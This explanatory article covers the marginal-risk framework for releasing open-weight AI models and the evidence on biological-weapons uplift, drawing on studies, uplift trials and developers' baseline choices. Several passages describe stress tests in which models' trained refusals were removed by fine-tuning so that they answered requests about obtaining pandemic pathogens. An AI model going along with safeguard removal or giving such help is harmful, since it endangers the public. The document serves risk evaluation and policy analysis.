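# The marginal-risk framework for open foundation models and AI biosecurity

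## What the framework asks and how it judged the bioweapons research

The marginal-risk framework is a method for judging how dangerous it is to publish an AI model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine how it responds to a user. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people reach it only through a service that the developer can monitor and withdraw. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) set out the framework. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and the paper uses "open foundation model" to mean an open-weight one. The framework compares what people can do after a release with what they could do without it, for instance by searching the web. The marginal risk is the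 added danger from deliberate misuse. "Marginal" means "additional" here, as in economics, so a marginal risk can be very large.

The proposal came during a dispute that had been building for several years. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, partly because it feared mass disinformation, and found no evidence of misuse in that time. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and users soon bypassed its filters and spread pornographic images, some resembling real people. In March 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers under a non-commercial licence. The weights leaked almost at once, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to complain. By the end of that year, a US executive order had required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available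 weights, and European negotiators had agreed to exempt open models from part of the EU's AI Act.

Biological weapons were prominent in the argument for restricting open models. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that some highly capable models could be too dangerous to release openly, and gave biological weapons as one reason. They did not claim that existing models were too risky. Kapoor and colleagues answered that, for bioweapons and several other kinds of misuse, nobody had done the research needed to say how much danger open weights add. Their position paper has 25 authors, most of them academics, but some worked at organisations that build, host or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla.

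### Five properties of open-weight models

Kapoor and colleagues trace both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models to five properties. One is broader access. A developer can try to limit downloads to researchers or adults, but such limits are hard to enforce, as the LLaMA leak showed. Expertise and the cost of computing power still keep some people out. Another property is greater customisability, which lets users adapt the model to their own purposes but also lets them undo the refusals that the developer trained into it. Closed models differ from open ones in degree here, since some closed developers also let customers adapt their models, and researchers have found that this can weaken refusals too.

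People can also run an open-weight model locally, on their own hardware. A hospital can then use it without sending patient records to another company. Local use makes monitoring weak as well, because the developer does not see what people ask. Where a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with the host, but neither of them can observe a private computer. The remaining property is that the developer cannot recall the weights. It can stop further downloads with the help of the sites that distribute them, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. (The argument for precaution rests largely on this property.)

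The properties matter for bioweapons because they disable the usual safeguards that stop a model from helping with harm. The developer of a closed model can, at least in theory, notice a dangerous pattern of questions and block the account, or restrict the model for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither. But Kapoor and colleagues also expect open models to speed up science, increase competition and spread decisions about acceptable model behaviour beyond a few companies, because of the same properties. The properties alone therefore do not settle whether a particular release is dangerous, so Kapoor and colleagues offer a procedure for assessing that.

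### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted the framework's six steps from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst applies them to one misuse vector at a time. A misuse vector is a specific way of causing deliberate harm with a model, such as phishing or bioterrorism.

The analyst starts with threat identification, which means specifying the misuse, who would carry it out, and how. A claim such as "AI could help terrorists" is too vague, because different actors need different kinds of help. A model that works well as a tutor might matter a great deal to a lone individual without laboratory training but hardly at all to a state programme that employs virologists.

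The next step is to assess the existing risk, meaning the risk without open-weight models. For bioweapons, the analyst has to describe how an individual or group could attempt an attack with the means already available, and how serious that danger is. The analyst cannot attribute danger that existed before a model's release to the release itself.

The analyst then describes the existing defences. In biology these include controls on buying materials and equipment, the population's immunity to diseases that have circulated before, and the small number of people with the necessary skills. The analyst also needs to know how well each defence works and against whom.

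The analyst then assesses the evidence of marginal risk. A language model adds little risk if it merely repeats what is in an encyclopedia or if existing defences would stop the attack anyway. The marginal risk is high if the model makes something new possible or if existing defences can no longer cope. For bioweapons, the natural test is to compare people who have a model and the internet with people who have the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues mention two early studies of this kind, from RAND and OpenAI, which found no significant gain in access to information. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack. The result can also depend considerably on the baseline, the situation with which a release is compared. An analyst who takes closed models as the baseline must examine how well their safeguards hold up in practice.

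The fifth step is to assess how easy it is to defend against new risks. Defences change in response to threats, and AI can help improve them. For bioweapons, an analyst would ask whether suppliers and governments could tighten their controls enough, and soon enough, to offset any help a model gives.

The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that models will improve at a certain rate or that attackers will be slow to adopt them. In the bioweapons case, Kapoor and colleagues single out two assumptions. The marginal risk would be higher if models could help with new threats as well as documented ones, and lower if the internet could help the same attackers just as much.

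Kapoor and colleagues recommend further policy measures where research shows marginal risks "significant enough to warrant concern", but they do not say how large such a risk must be, and the framework's six steps do not produce a number. Two people could therefore agree on all six steps and still disagree about whether to release a model.

### One low verdict and one high one

The framework doesn't always lead to a reassuring conclusion, even though older technology can nearly always do part of what a new model does. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples and reached different results.

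The first example was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The authors judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low as of February 2024. Attackers had used automated tools for this purpose for years, and the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open-weight models. Closed models offered no clear safety advantage, because a request to find a flaw in code looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or from a programmer who wants to repair it, and a developer that monitors its service may not be able to tell them apart. Defenders could also use the same models and had better access to their own systems. The authors stated that their judgment assumed that defenders would keep up their investment and their access to the best tools, and that better models would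 not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Far more capable models have appeared since, so an analyst would have to test those assumptions again before relying on the judgment.

The other example was non-consensual intimate imagery, sexual images of real people made or altered without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk in this case, also as of February 2024. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. Open-weight models still made the problem worse by letting people without technical skill produce images of a specific person, and journalists and officials had already documented real cases. Because the models ran on ordinary laptops and even phones, Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop them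 from spreading. They saw more promise in acting against models tailored to this purpose and against the distribution of the images.

In this second verdict, Kapoor and colleagues counted greater ease for non-experts as marginal risk, even though Photoshop already existed. That reasoning bears on bioweapons, where concern about language models is also largely about ease for non-experts. But the evidence on bioweapons in 2024 consisted of forecasts and a few small studies, whereas intimate imagery already had documented victims.

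### A hackathon on pandemic agents

For bioweapons, Kapoor and colleagues assessed one study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues. Gopal and colleagues wanted to know whether the continued release of weights would help malicious people cause mass death once models became more capable. The corresponding author, Kevin Esvelt, works at the MIT Media Laboratory and at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies how to prevent catastrophic pandemics. Several co-authors share one or both affiliations.

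The team could not test future models, so they used a current one as a stand-in. They reasoned that a future model with reliable safeguards would refuse any dangerous request, however cleverly it was phrased, while the models of 2023 refused reliably only when the bad intent was obvious. They therefore told participants to make their pretended intentions as plain as possible, so that an ordinary model would respond as a well-protected future model should. They recruited 17 people from the Boston area, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to find out how feasible it would be to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The team chose a virus that they thought was very unlikely to spread today, because most people have some immunity to its relatives. Each participant questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 side by side, the standard version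 and one that others had modified to remove its refusals. Participants could also search the web for papers that the models suggested.

Among the 11 participants who followed the instructions closely, the standard version almost always refused to answer, while the modified version nearly always tried. All but one of the participants who gave their impressions found the modified version much more helpful. Nobody assembled a complete plan in the one to three hours they had, though one person came very close, and the models' factual errors and invented references wasted much of the participants' time. The researchers, who knew what to look for, could get the modified version to supply every piece of information that participants had missed. They concluded that sufficiently capable future models will help people cause pandemics unless developers safeguard them, and that releasing the weights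 makes the safeguards trivial to remove. They proposed that developers who release weights should be liable for catastrophic misuse and insured against it.

The study had no group of participants who worked with the internet alone. Since everyone had both versions of the model and the web, the comparison could measure the effect of the refusals but not the effect of the model itself. The team also drew its checklist of key information from online and scientific sources, so every item was available without a language model, at least to an expert.

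Kapoor and colleagues graded the study on each of their six steps.

| Step | Grade | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Clear | Individuals without training could obtain pandemic-causing pathogens |
| Existing risk | Absent | No analysis of how someone could attempt bioterrorism without open-weight models |
| Existing defences | Partial | Some discussion of immunity and scarce skills, none of controls on materials, and no assessment of effectiveness |
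| Evidence of marginal risk | Absent | No comparison with information on the internet, and no analysis of how the safeguards of closed models fail |
| Ease of defence | Absent | Proposals for liability and insurance, without evidence that these would work |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Absent | No analysis of how capabilities would develop or how far the internet could help the same attackers |

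Some of these grades are debatable. Gopal and colleagues acknowledged that the models of 2023 had arguably not yet crossed the threshold at which open release does more harm than good, and said they were extrapolating from past progress. They stated this assumption but hardly analyzed it. The most important grade is for marginal risk, where their research has a clear gap.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed one study for each of seven misuse vectors and found six incomplete, including the bioweapons study. The exception, a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, measured how common such material was on the relevant forums (under 1 per cent of the total) and described existing legal and technical defences. A complete assessment was therefore possible, at least where researchers could observe the harm directly. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that the incomplete studies were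 not necessarily flawed. They had selected studies that discussed openness, whether or not these set out to compare open models with anything else, and they objected only that the six could not establish an increased risk on their own.

### The argument over the missing control group

Others had noticed the gap within days of the study appearing. The fullest criticism came from the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong. 1a3orn proposed two conditions for any biological case against open-weight models. The model must provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. If materials and practical work account for nearly all the difficulty, even a perfect source of information removes very little of it. On this view, the hackathon could not support the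 conclusion that open weights are dangerous, because without a control group it could not have produced the opposite result.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that they did not claim that language models offer information unavailable elsewhere. They argued that models summarise difficult material, answer follow-up questions and save the user from combing through many pages, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". 1a3orn replied that one could have said the same about search engines when the alternative was a library of printed journals, and few people would conclude that search engines should be illegal. The reply has some force against the argument as Gopal and colleagues stated it, but it does not show that the added ease is small, and the hackathon did not measure how much easier models made the task.

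In a reply on LessWrong, one of the study's co-authors agreed that a control group with Google search would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. The co-author also accepted that the results did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts, but still defended the claim about future models. The co-author argued that language models are useful mainly as cheap expert tutors, and that a good tutor can help with practical questions in laboratory work as well as with facts. The co-author asked whether sceptics would also bet that language models would have almost no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years, and if not, why weapons research should be different.

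This is a better argument than the hackathon itself provided, but it doesn't settle whether open models add risk beyond that of closed ones. Much of what a biology tutor teaches is innocent, and a closed model with good safeguards would teach it too. 1a3orn had asked whether an introduction to biotechnology from a model without refusals would speed up weapons work compared with one from a safeguarded model plus the published literature. If the dangerous help is mostly ordinary laboratory advice, the tutor argument is more a reason for concern about capable models in general than about open weights.

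In *Public Weights?* (2023), Jeff Kaufman explained why people had read the study so differently. He worked at SecureBio with some of its authors but was writing in a personal capacity. He thought the study mixed two claims. The first is that publishing weights lets other people remove the safeguards easily. The second is that the models of the day, without safeguards, already helped people get the key information for causing a pandemic. Kaufman thought the study demonstrated the first claim "pretty well". Only the second claim called for a hackathon, since a researcher can find out whether a model will answer by asking it, and testing this claim required a control group without language models. Kaufman guessed that such a group would do quite a bit worse, though the chance of this was only 17 per cent on a prediction market he cited.

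The finding about safeguards addresses one component of marginal risk in the framework. It shows that a developer cannot rely on trained refusals to keep users from extracting information from an open-weight model. How much this matters depends on how much that information adds to what is already available elsewhere, which the study did not determine for the models of 2023.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

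According to Kapoor and colleagues, even a complete assessment would not settle whether to release a model, because the framework has no way to weigh the marginal risks of openness against its marginal benefits, or to count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. A government that found substantial biological risk would still have to judge whether the gains to medical research outweigh it, and a finding of low risk would not show that a release is worthwhile.

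The framework also covers only known risks. An analyst has to name a misuse vector before taking the first step, so the assessment leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues call these "unknown unknowns". They also set aside AI takeover scenarios, which they regard as speculative.

The framework can show where different parties would need to act together, but it cannot make them do so. The authors give the example of intimate imagery, where model developers would have to coordinate with social media platforms and sites that host customised models. For bioweapons, these parties would include the companies that sell biological materials and equipment, over which the developer of an open-weight model has no authority.

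## What trials against internet access have found

Researchers have since run the comparison that was missing from the 2023 hackathon. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign participants to one of two groups, called arms. One arm may use the internet, and the other may use the internet and a model. Random assignment keeps the more skilled participants from concentrating in one arm. Everyone attempts the same task with the same time limit and equipment. Experts then score the work without knowing which arm it came from, because a grader who expects a model to help might mark its users more generously. The uplift is the difference between the two arms' results.

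Such a trial can measure knowledge, planning or laboratory work. To test knowledge, researchers ask participants questions about biology. To test planning, they ask for a written account of how to carry out a project or an attack, and experts judge whether it would work. In a laboratory trial, participants do the practical work themselves, with harmless materials. Laboratory trials come closest to measuring how hard it is to make a weapon, but they are expensive and can take months to plan and run, so few exist.

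Most of the trials below used closed models. Their results still bear on open-weight models, because an open-weight model of similar ability should help its users at least as much once they have removed its refusals. (Some developers compare one model with another instead, as in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which answers a different question.)

### The two studies of 2024

Kapoor and colleagues could cite only two studies with an internet-only arm, and neither involved laboratory work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise at RAND, a US policy research organisation, in which researchers posed as malicious groups. Twelve teams of three were split evenly across four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Each team had seven weeks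 to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four biology experts and four security experts rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The study combined the biological and operational ratings by taking the square root of their product, so a plan weak in either scored low.

Plans written with the internet alone averaged 3.52, and those written with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached the "satisfactory" range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help plan a biological attack. The trial had only 12 teams, four of which worked without a model, and that is a small sample for such a strong conclusion.

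Differences between the teams also seem to have mattered more than the models did. RAND added three teams with other backgrounds, all of which had a model. Two of these knew little about biology or language models, and they produced the worst and third-worst plans of all 15. The third was skilled at getting around refusals and produced the best plan, but mainly by reading the scientific literature carefully, and fewer experts scored its plan. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The trial therefore partly measured the strength of that model's refusals, which would not hold back the user of an open-weight model.

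OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who did not know which participants had GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and how difficult participants found each task.

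On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and their completeness by 0.82. The students gained 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI found no clear effect on the other three measures, and judged none of the differences statistically significant.

That judgment depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI had compared the arms on every measure, for every task, and separately for biologists and students. When researchers make many comparisons, a few will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons the threshold for each is 0.5 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*,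 reported that critics objected mainly to this correction.

The critics have a reasonable case, because accuracy was the most direct measure of whether GPT-4 improved access to dangerous information, which the trial was meant to test. However, choosing accuracy after seeing the results would bring back the risk of false positives that the correction is meant to reduce. OpenAI warned that significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas missing a real danger could do far more harm. GPT-4 probably helped the biologists somewhat, but OpenAI did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. It also noted that bioterrorism had remained rare even though detailed instructions were already easy to find online, which it took as a sign that laboratory access and expertise were more likely than information to be the main obstacles.

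### Large gains on knowledge

Tests of knowledge have since shown the clearest gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several models. The other 47 could program, and most did one longer task under only one of these conditions.

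The novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to over 17 per cent with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, which is still a very large gain.

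On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with models. Experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2 per cent. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study's design gave novices ample time, so the comparison may overstate how well novices did relative to experts. Models failed to help on only one task set, in which everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to find the right source, which is presumably a large part of how models help.

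Six of the eight task sets consist of written questions, and the results for those six come from only ten people. These participants switched between conditions in a fixed order rather than at random, and, as in most such trials, they knew when they had a model. These weaknesses make the exact size of the gain uncertain, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it.

### Weaker evidence on planning

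Participants in planning trials have gained less. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unnamed model before Amazon released it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Of 527 participants, 139 worked on a biological scenario. They had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not completed a biology degree. One group wrote a plan with the internet alone, and another with the model. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Biology and security experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

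Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and amounted to at least 10 per cent of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the team found less sign of uplift in biology than in the other three fields. Because the standard is demanding, the biological result doesn't show that the model had no effect. The revision test, however, could overstate uplift. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of any improvement may have come from a second day's work.

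Biologists appear to gain more from models than novices do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results that the developer Anthropic published from its own trials with experts. Experts using Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory plans as those without it. For Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, the ratio was 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. Anthropic judged the next version, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful and more prone to critical errors. The ratios come from small samples and have no confidence intervals, so Anterola and colleagues caution that both the rise and the later fall could be noise. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that no plan written with a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, was both greatly improved by the model's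 help and likely to succeed.

An attack plan that scores nearly twice as high is also not necessarily twice as likely to succeed, because one serious mistake can make it fail however many of its other steps are correct.

### In the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a routine procedure that took about three days. Five had the internet alone, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without.

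The trial was too small to estimate the size of an effect well. If four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of them would land in the model's arm by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the arms. For later trials, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended tasks that few people can complete without AI, because a trial cannot detect much benefit from a model if nearly everyone succeeds anyway. They also advised dividing the work into segments and letting participants continue after a failure, so that researchers can see where a model helps. They had previously tried an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, but its instructions to volunteers repeatedly included pressing red buttons that the machines did not have.

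The largest public laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without the separate filters that screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus. They received no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed. The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

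Only nine people completed all three tasks, four with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent). The arms differed more on individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the model users succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, the completion rate was higher among model users. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Models seem to have helped novices somewhat, but there is no good evidence that they helped novices finish the whole sequence.

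The trial left out several difficulties that a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did some tasks that the team had simplified. But they worked only four hours a day and could not use the models outside those hours.

### What a null result can rule out

A result like this is easy to misread as proof that models do not help. Suppose that a model doubles the share of people who complete a task, from 5 to 10 per cent, and that a trial has 75 people in each arm. On average, about four people would succeed without the model and seven or eight with it. Luck can easily shift such small counts by several people. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two percentages varies by luck, is

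√(0.05 × 0.95 / 75 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 75) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 percentage points. Under the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, a difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 8.4 points. The true difference is only 5 points, so the trial detects it only when luck adds another 3.4. This happens about one time in five. In the other four cases, researchers would report no significant difference even though the model had doubled the success rate. To detect the doubling four times in five, they would need about 430 people in each arm.

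Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and calculated afterwards that their trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. The trial lost most of its statistical power because the tasks were harder than they expected.

A trial of this size can still rule out very large effects. If a model raised success from 5 to 25 per cent, a trial with 75 people in each arm would detect the difference about 19 times in 20. In the Cambridge trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them, but they are very unlikely to have made success five or ten times as likely. This is useful evidence that the models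 of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within two months. It is much weaker evidence about people with some training, whom the trial excluded.

### Why knowledge does not carry over to the laboratory

An attack consists of several stages, and the attacker has to get through all of them. Anterola and colleagues write the overall chance of success as a product,

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

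where each p is the chance of completing one stage after succeeding at the earlier ones. With invented figures, suppose that someone using the internet has an 80 per cent chance of finding the necessary information, a 50 per cent chance of making a workable plan and a 2 per cent chance of completing the laboratory work. The overall chance is 0.8 per cent. A model that supplied all the information perfectly would raise this only to 1 per cent, because most of the information was already within reach. A model that raised the chance at the laboratory stage from 2 to 6 per cent would triple the overall chance, to 2.4 per cent.

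Models can therefore do very well on knowledge tests without adding nearly as much danger. Anterola and colleagues found that models had reached the ceiling on some tests of basic information about biological threats. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the best model scored about 52 per cent in 2026. Measured uplift across the whole process remained low and uncertain. Anterola and colleagues add that the practical stages may protect less than the formula suggests, since an attacker can sometimes choose between several routes and laboratory automation could make some stages easier. Nobody can check such estimates against real cases because sophisticated attacks have been so rare.

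Users also don't get the full benefit of a model's ability. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. Experts usually write test questions in precise technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the Cambridge trial, models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use, and people who used them more did no better at growing cells. Participants in both arms rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows manual skills better than text does. The shortfall may shrink as people get better at using models.

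*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same distinction between information and practical skill throughout. It also notes that a model can be more capable when software lets it plan and use other tools. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by a former biodefence researcher, is mainly about the gap between test results and real-world risk.

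### How old the tested models are

All the trials with named models used models older than the best ones available in December 2026.

| Trial | What participants did | Models | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Wrote attack plans | Two unnamed models | More than 3 years |
| OpenAI | Completed written tasks | GPT-4 | About 3½ years |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory work | o1 | About 2 years |
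| Zhang and colleagues | Solved problems at a computer | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | About 1½ years |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | The best of mid-2025 from three developers | About 1½ years |
| Anthropic, in Anterola and colleagues | Wrote laboratory plans | Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos Preview | 8 to 19 months |
| Gupta and colleagues | Wrote attack plans | Unnamed pre-release model | Unknown (published July 2026) |

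The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that even if OpenAI's study showed that GPT-4 could not get a malicious expert over the threshold, it would not show whether GPT-5 could. The same objection now applies to the laboratory trials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do. Reflection reported in November 2026 that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials of more capable models, so newer results may follow.

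## The choice of baseline and how small increases add up

The trials described above compared a model with the internet. Developers who are about to release a model often compare it with other models instead, and this can change the answer a great deal. The marginal risk of a release is

R(B + M) − R(B),

where B is the baseline, M is the new model, and R is the risk of a particular harm. The formula gives no answer until someone decides what B includes.

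Some invented figures show how much the marginal risk depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose an attempted biological attack has a 1 per cent chance of success if the attackers have only the internet. Closed models, whose safeguards sometimes fail, raise the chance to 1.4 per cent, and the open-weight models that anyone can already download raise it to 1.9 per cent. A developer then releases an open-weight model that can do everything the older ones can and slightly more, and the chance becomes 2 per cent.

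| Baseline | Risk before | Risk after | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 percentage point |
| Internet and closed models with imperfect safeguards | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.6 points |
| All of these and existing open-weight models | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.1 points |

All three results are correct. The internet-only figure measures how much more dangerous the world is with this model than before modern AI. The comparison with closed models measures what an open release adds when people can already get some help from closed ones. The smallest figure measures what changes on the day of release. Kapoor and colleagues' framework permits any of these baselines.

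Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call a baseline "pre-AI" if it excludes modern AI systems and "post-AI" if it includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers do not consistently specify in their safety policies which baseline they use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that some developers compare a model with human performance or with their own previous model. Someone who reads only that a release has "low marginal risk" therefore cannot tell what the developer has found.

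### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Because a developer can do little once weights are public, they put more emphasis than in earlier releases on the harm the model could add beyond what existing technology already made possible. They trained the model further until it almost never refused and was as good at biology as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least $1 million worth of computing power but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

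The team compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by defeating its safeguards. This choice favours release because it assumes that closed models' safeguards give no protection, which makes the baseline as dangerous as possible.

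The enhanced gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four other tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. Without the extra training, gpt-oss stood out less, and on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what the best models could do. OpenAI considered these findings when it decided to release the model.

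The team did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead and made the comparison err on the side of caution. The scores were also imprecise, and most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

The study also had no participants who attempted the tasks with the internet alone, so it could not measure uplift over web search. It did allow an indirect comparison with a fixed standard, because OpenAI had earlier judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological capability, at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. If that judgment was wrong, a finding that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 would offer little reassurance.

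### Reflection's test of Beam

By November 2026, gpt-oss had become part of the baseline. When the developer Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, it compared Beam with 12 other open models, including the larger gpt-oss model. Beam had the highest score, 61 per cent, on a SecureBio test about laboratory work with human pathogens, but four others were within about a point of it. Biologists who answered questions in their own fields had a median score below 31 per cent. Reflection judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

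Reflection also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for making a dangerous virus. Half could use only Beam and the other half only Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert scored the plans against a weighted checklist of 14 elements. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

The gap between these means depends almost entirely on one person. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total, and without this person the group's mean would have been about 1.1. Beam also refuses dangerous biological requests much more often than Kimi K3, which may have held its users back. These refusals would not hinder someone who had removed them from the model.

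Reflection acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant and concluded only that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial cannot support even that conclusion. If one person in ten gets a high score, the true rate could plausibly be anything from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent. The trial also had no group without a model, and nobody could combine a model with the internet, as a real attacker would.

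The OpenAI and Reflection studies provide some evidence that each release added little to what people could already download. Neither shows how much open-weight models as a group have raised the risk above the level with internet access alone. The differences between the models in a comparison would be small whether all of them were harmless or all were equally dangerous.

### Clauses about competitors

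Developers of closed models also use other companies' models as a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined companies' safety frameworks for handling severe risks. Of the 13 organisations that had published one by October 2025, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company and version | Provision |
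|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without equivalent ones; would then urge the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower its safeguards if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk; must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust a model's security level if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
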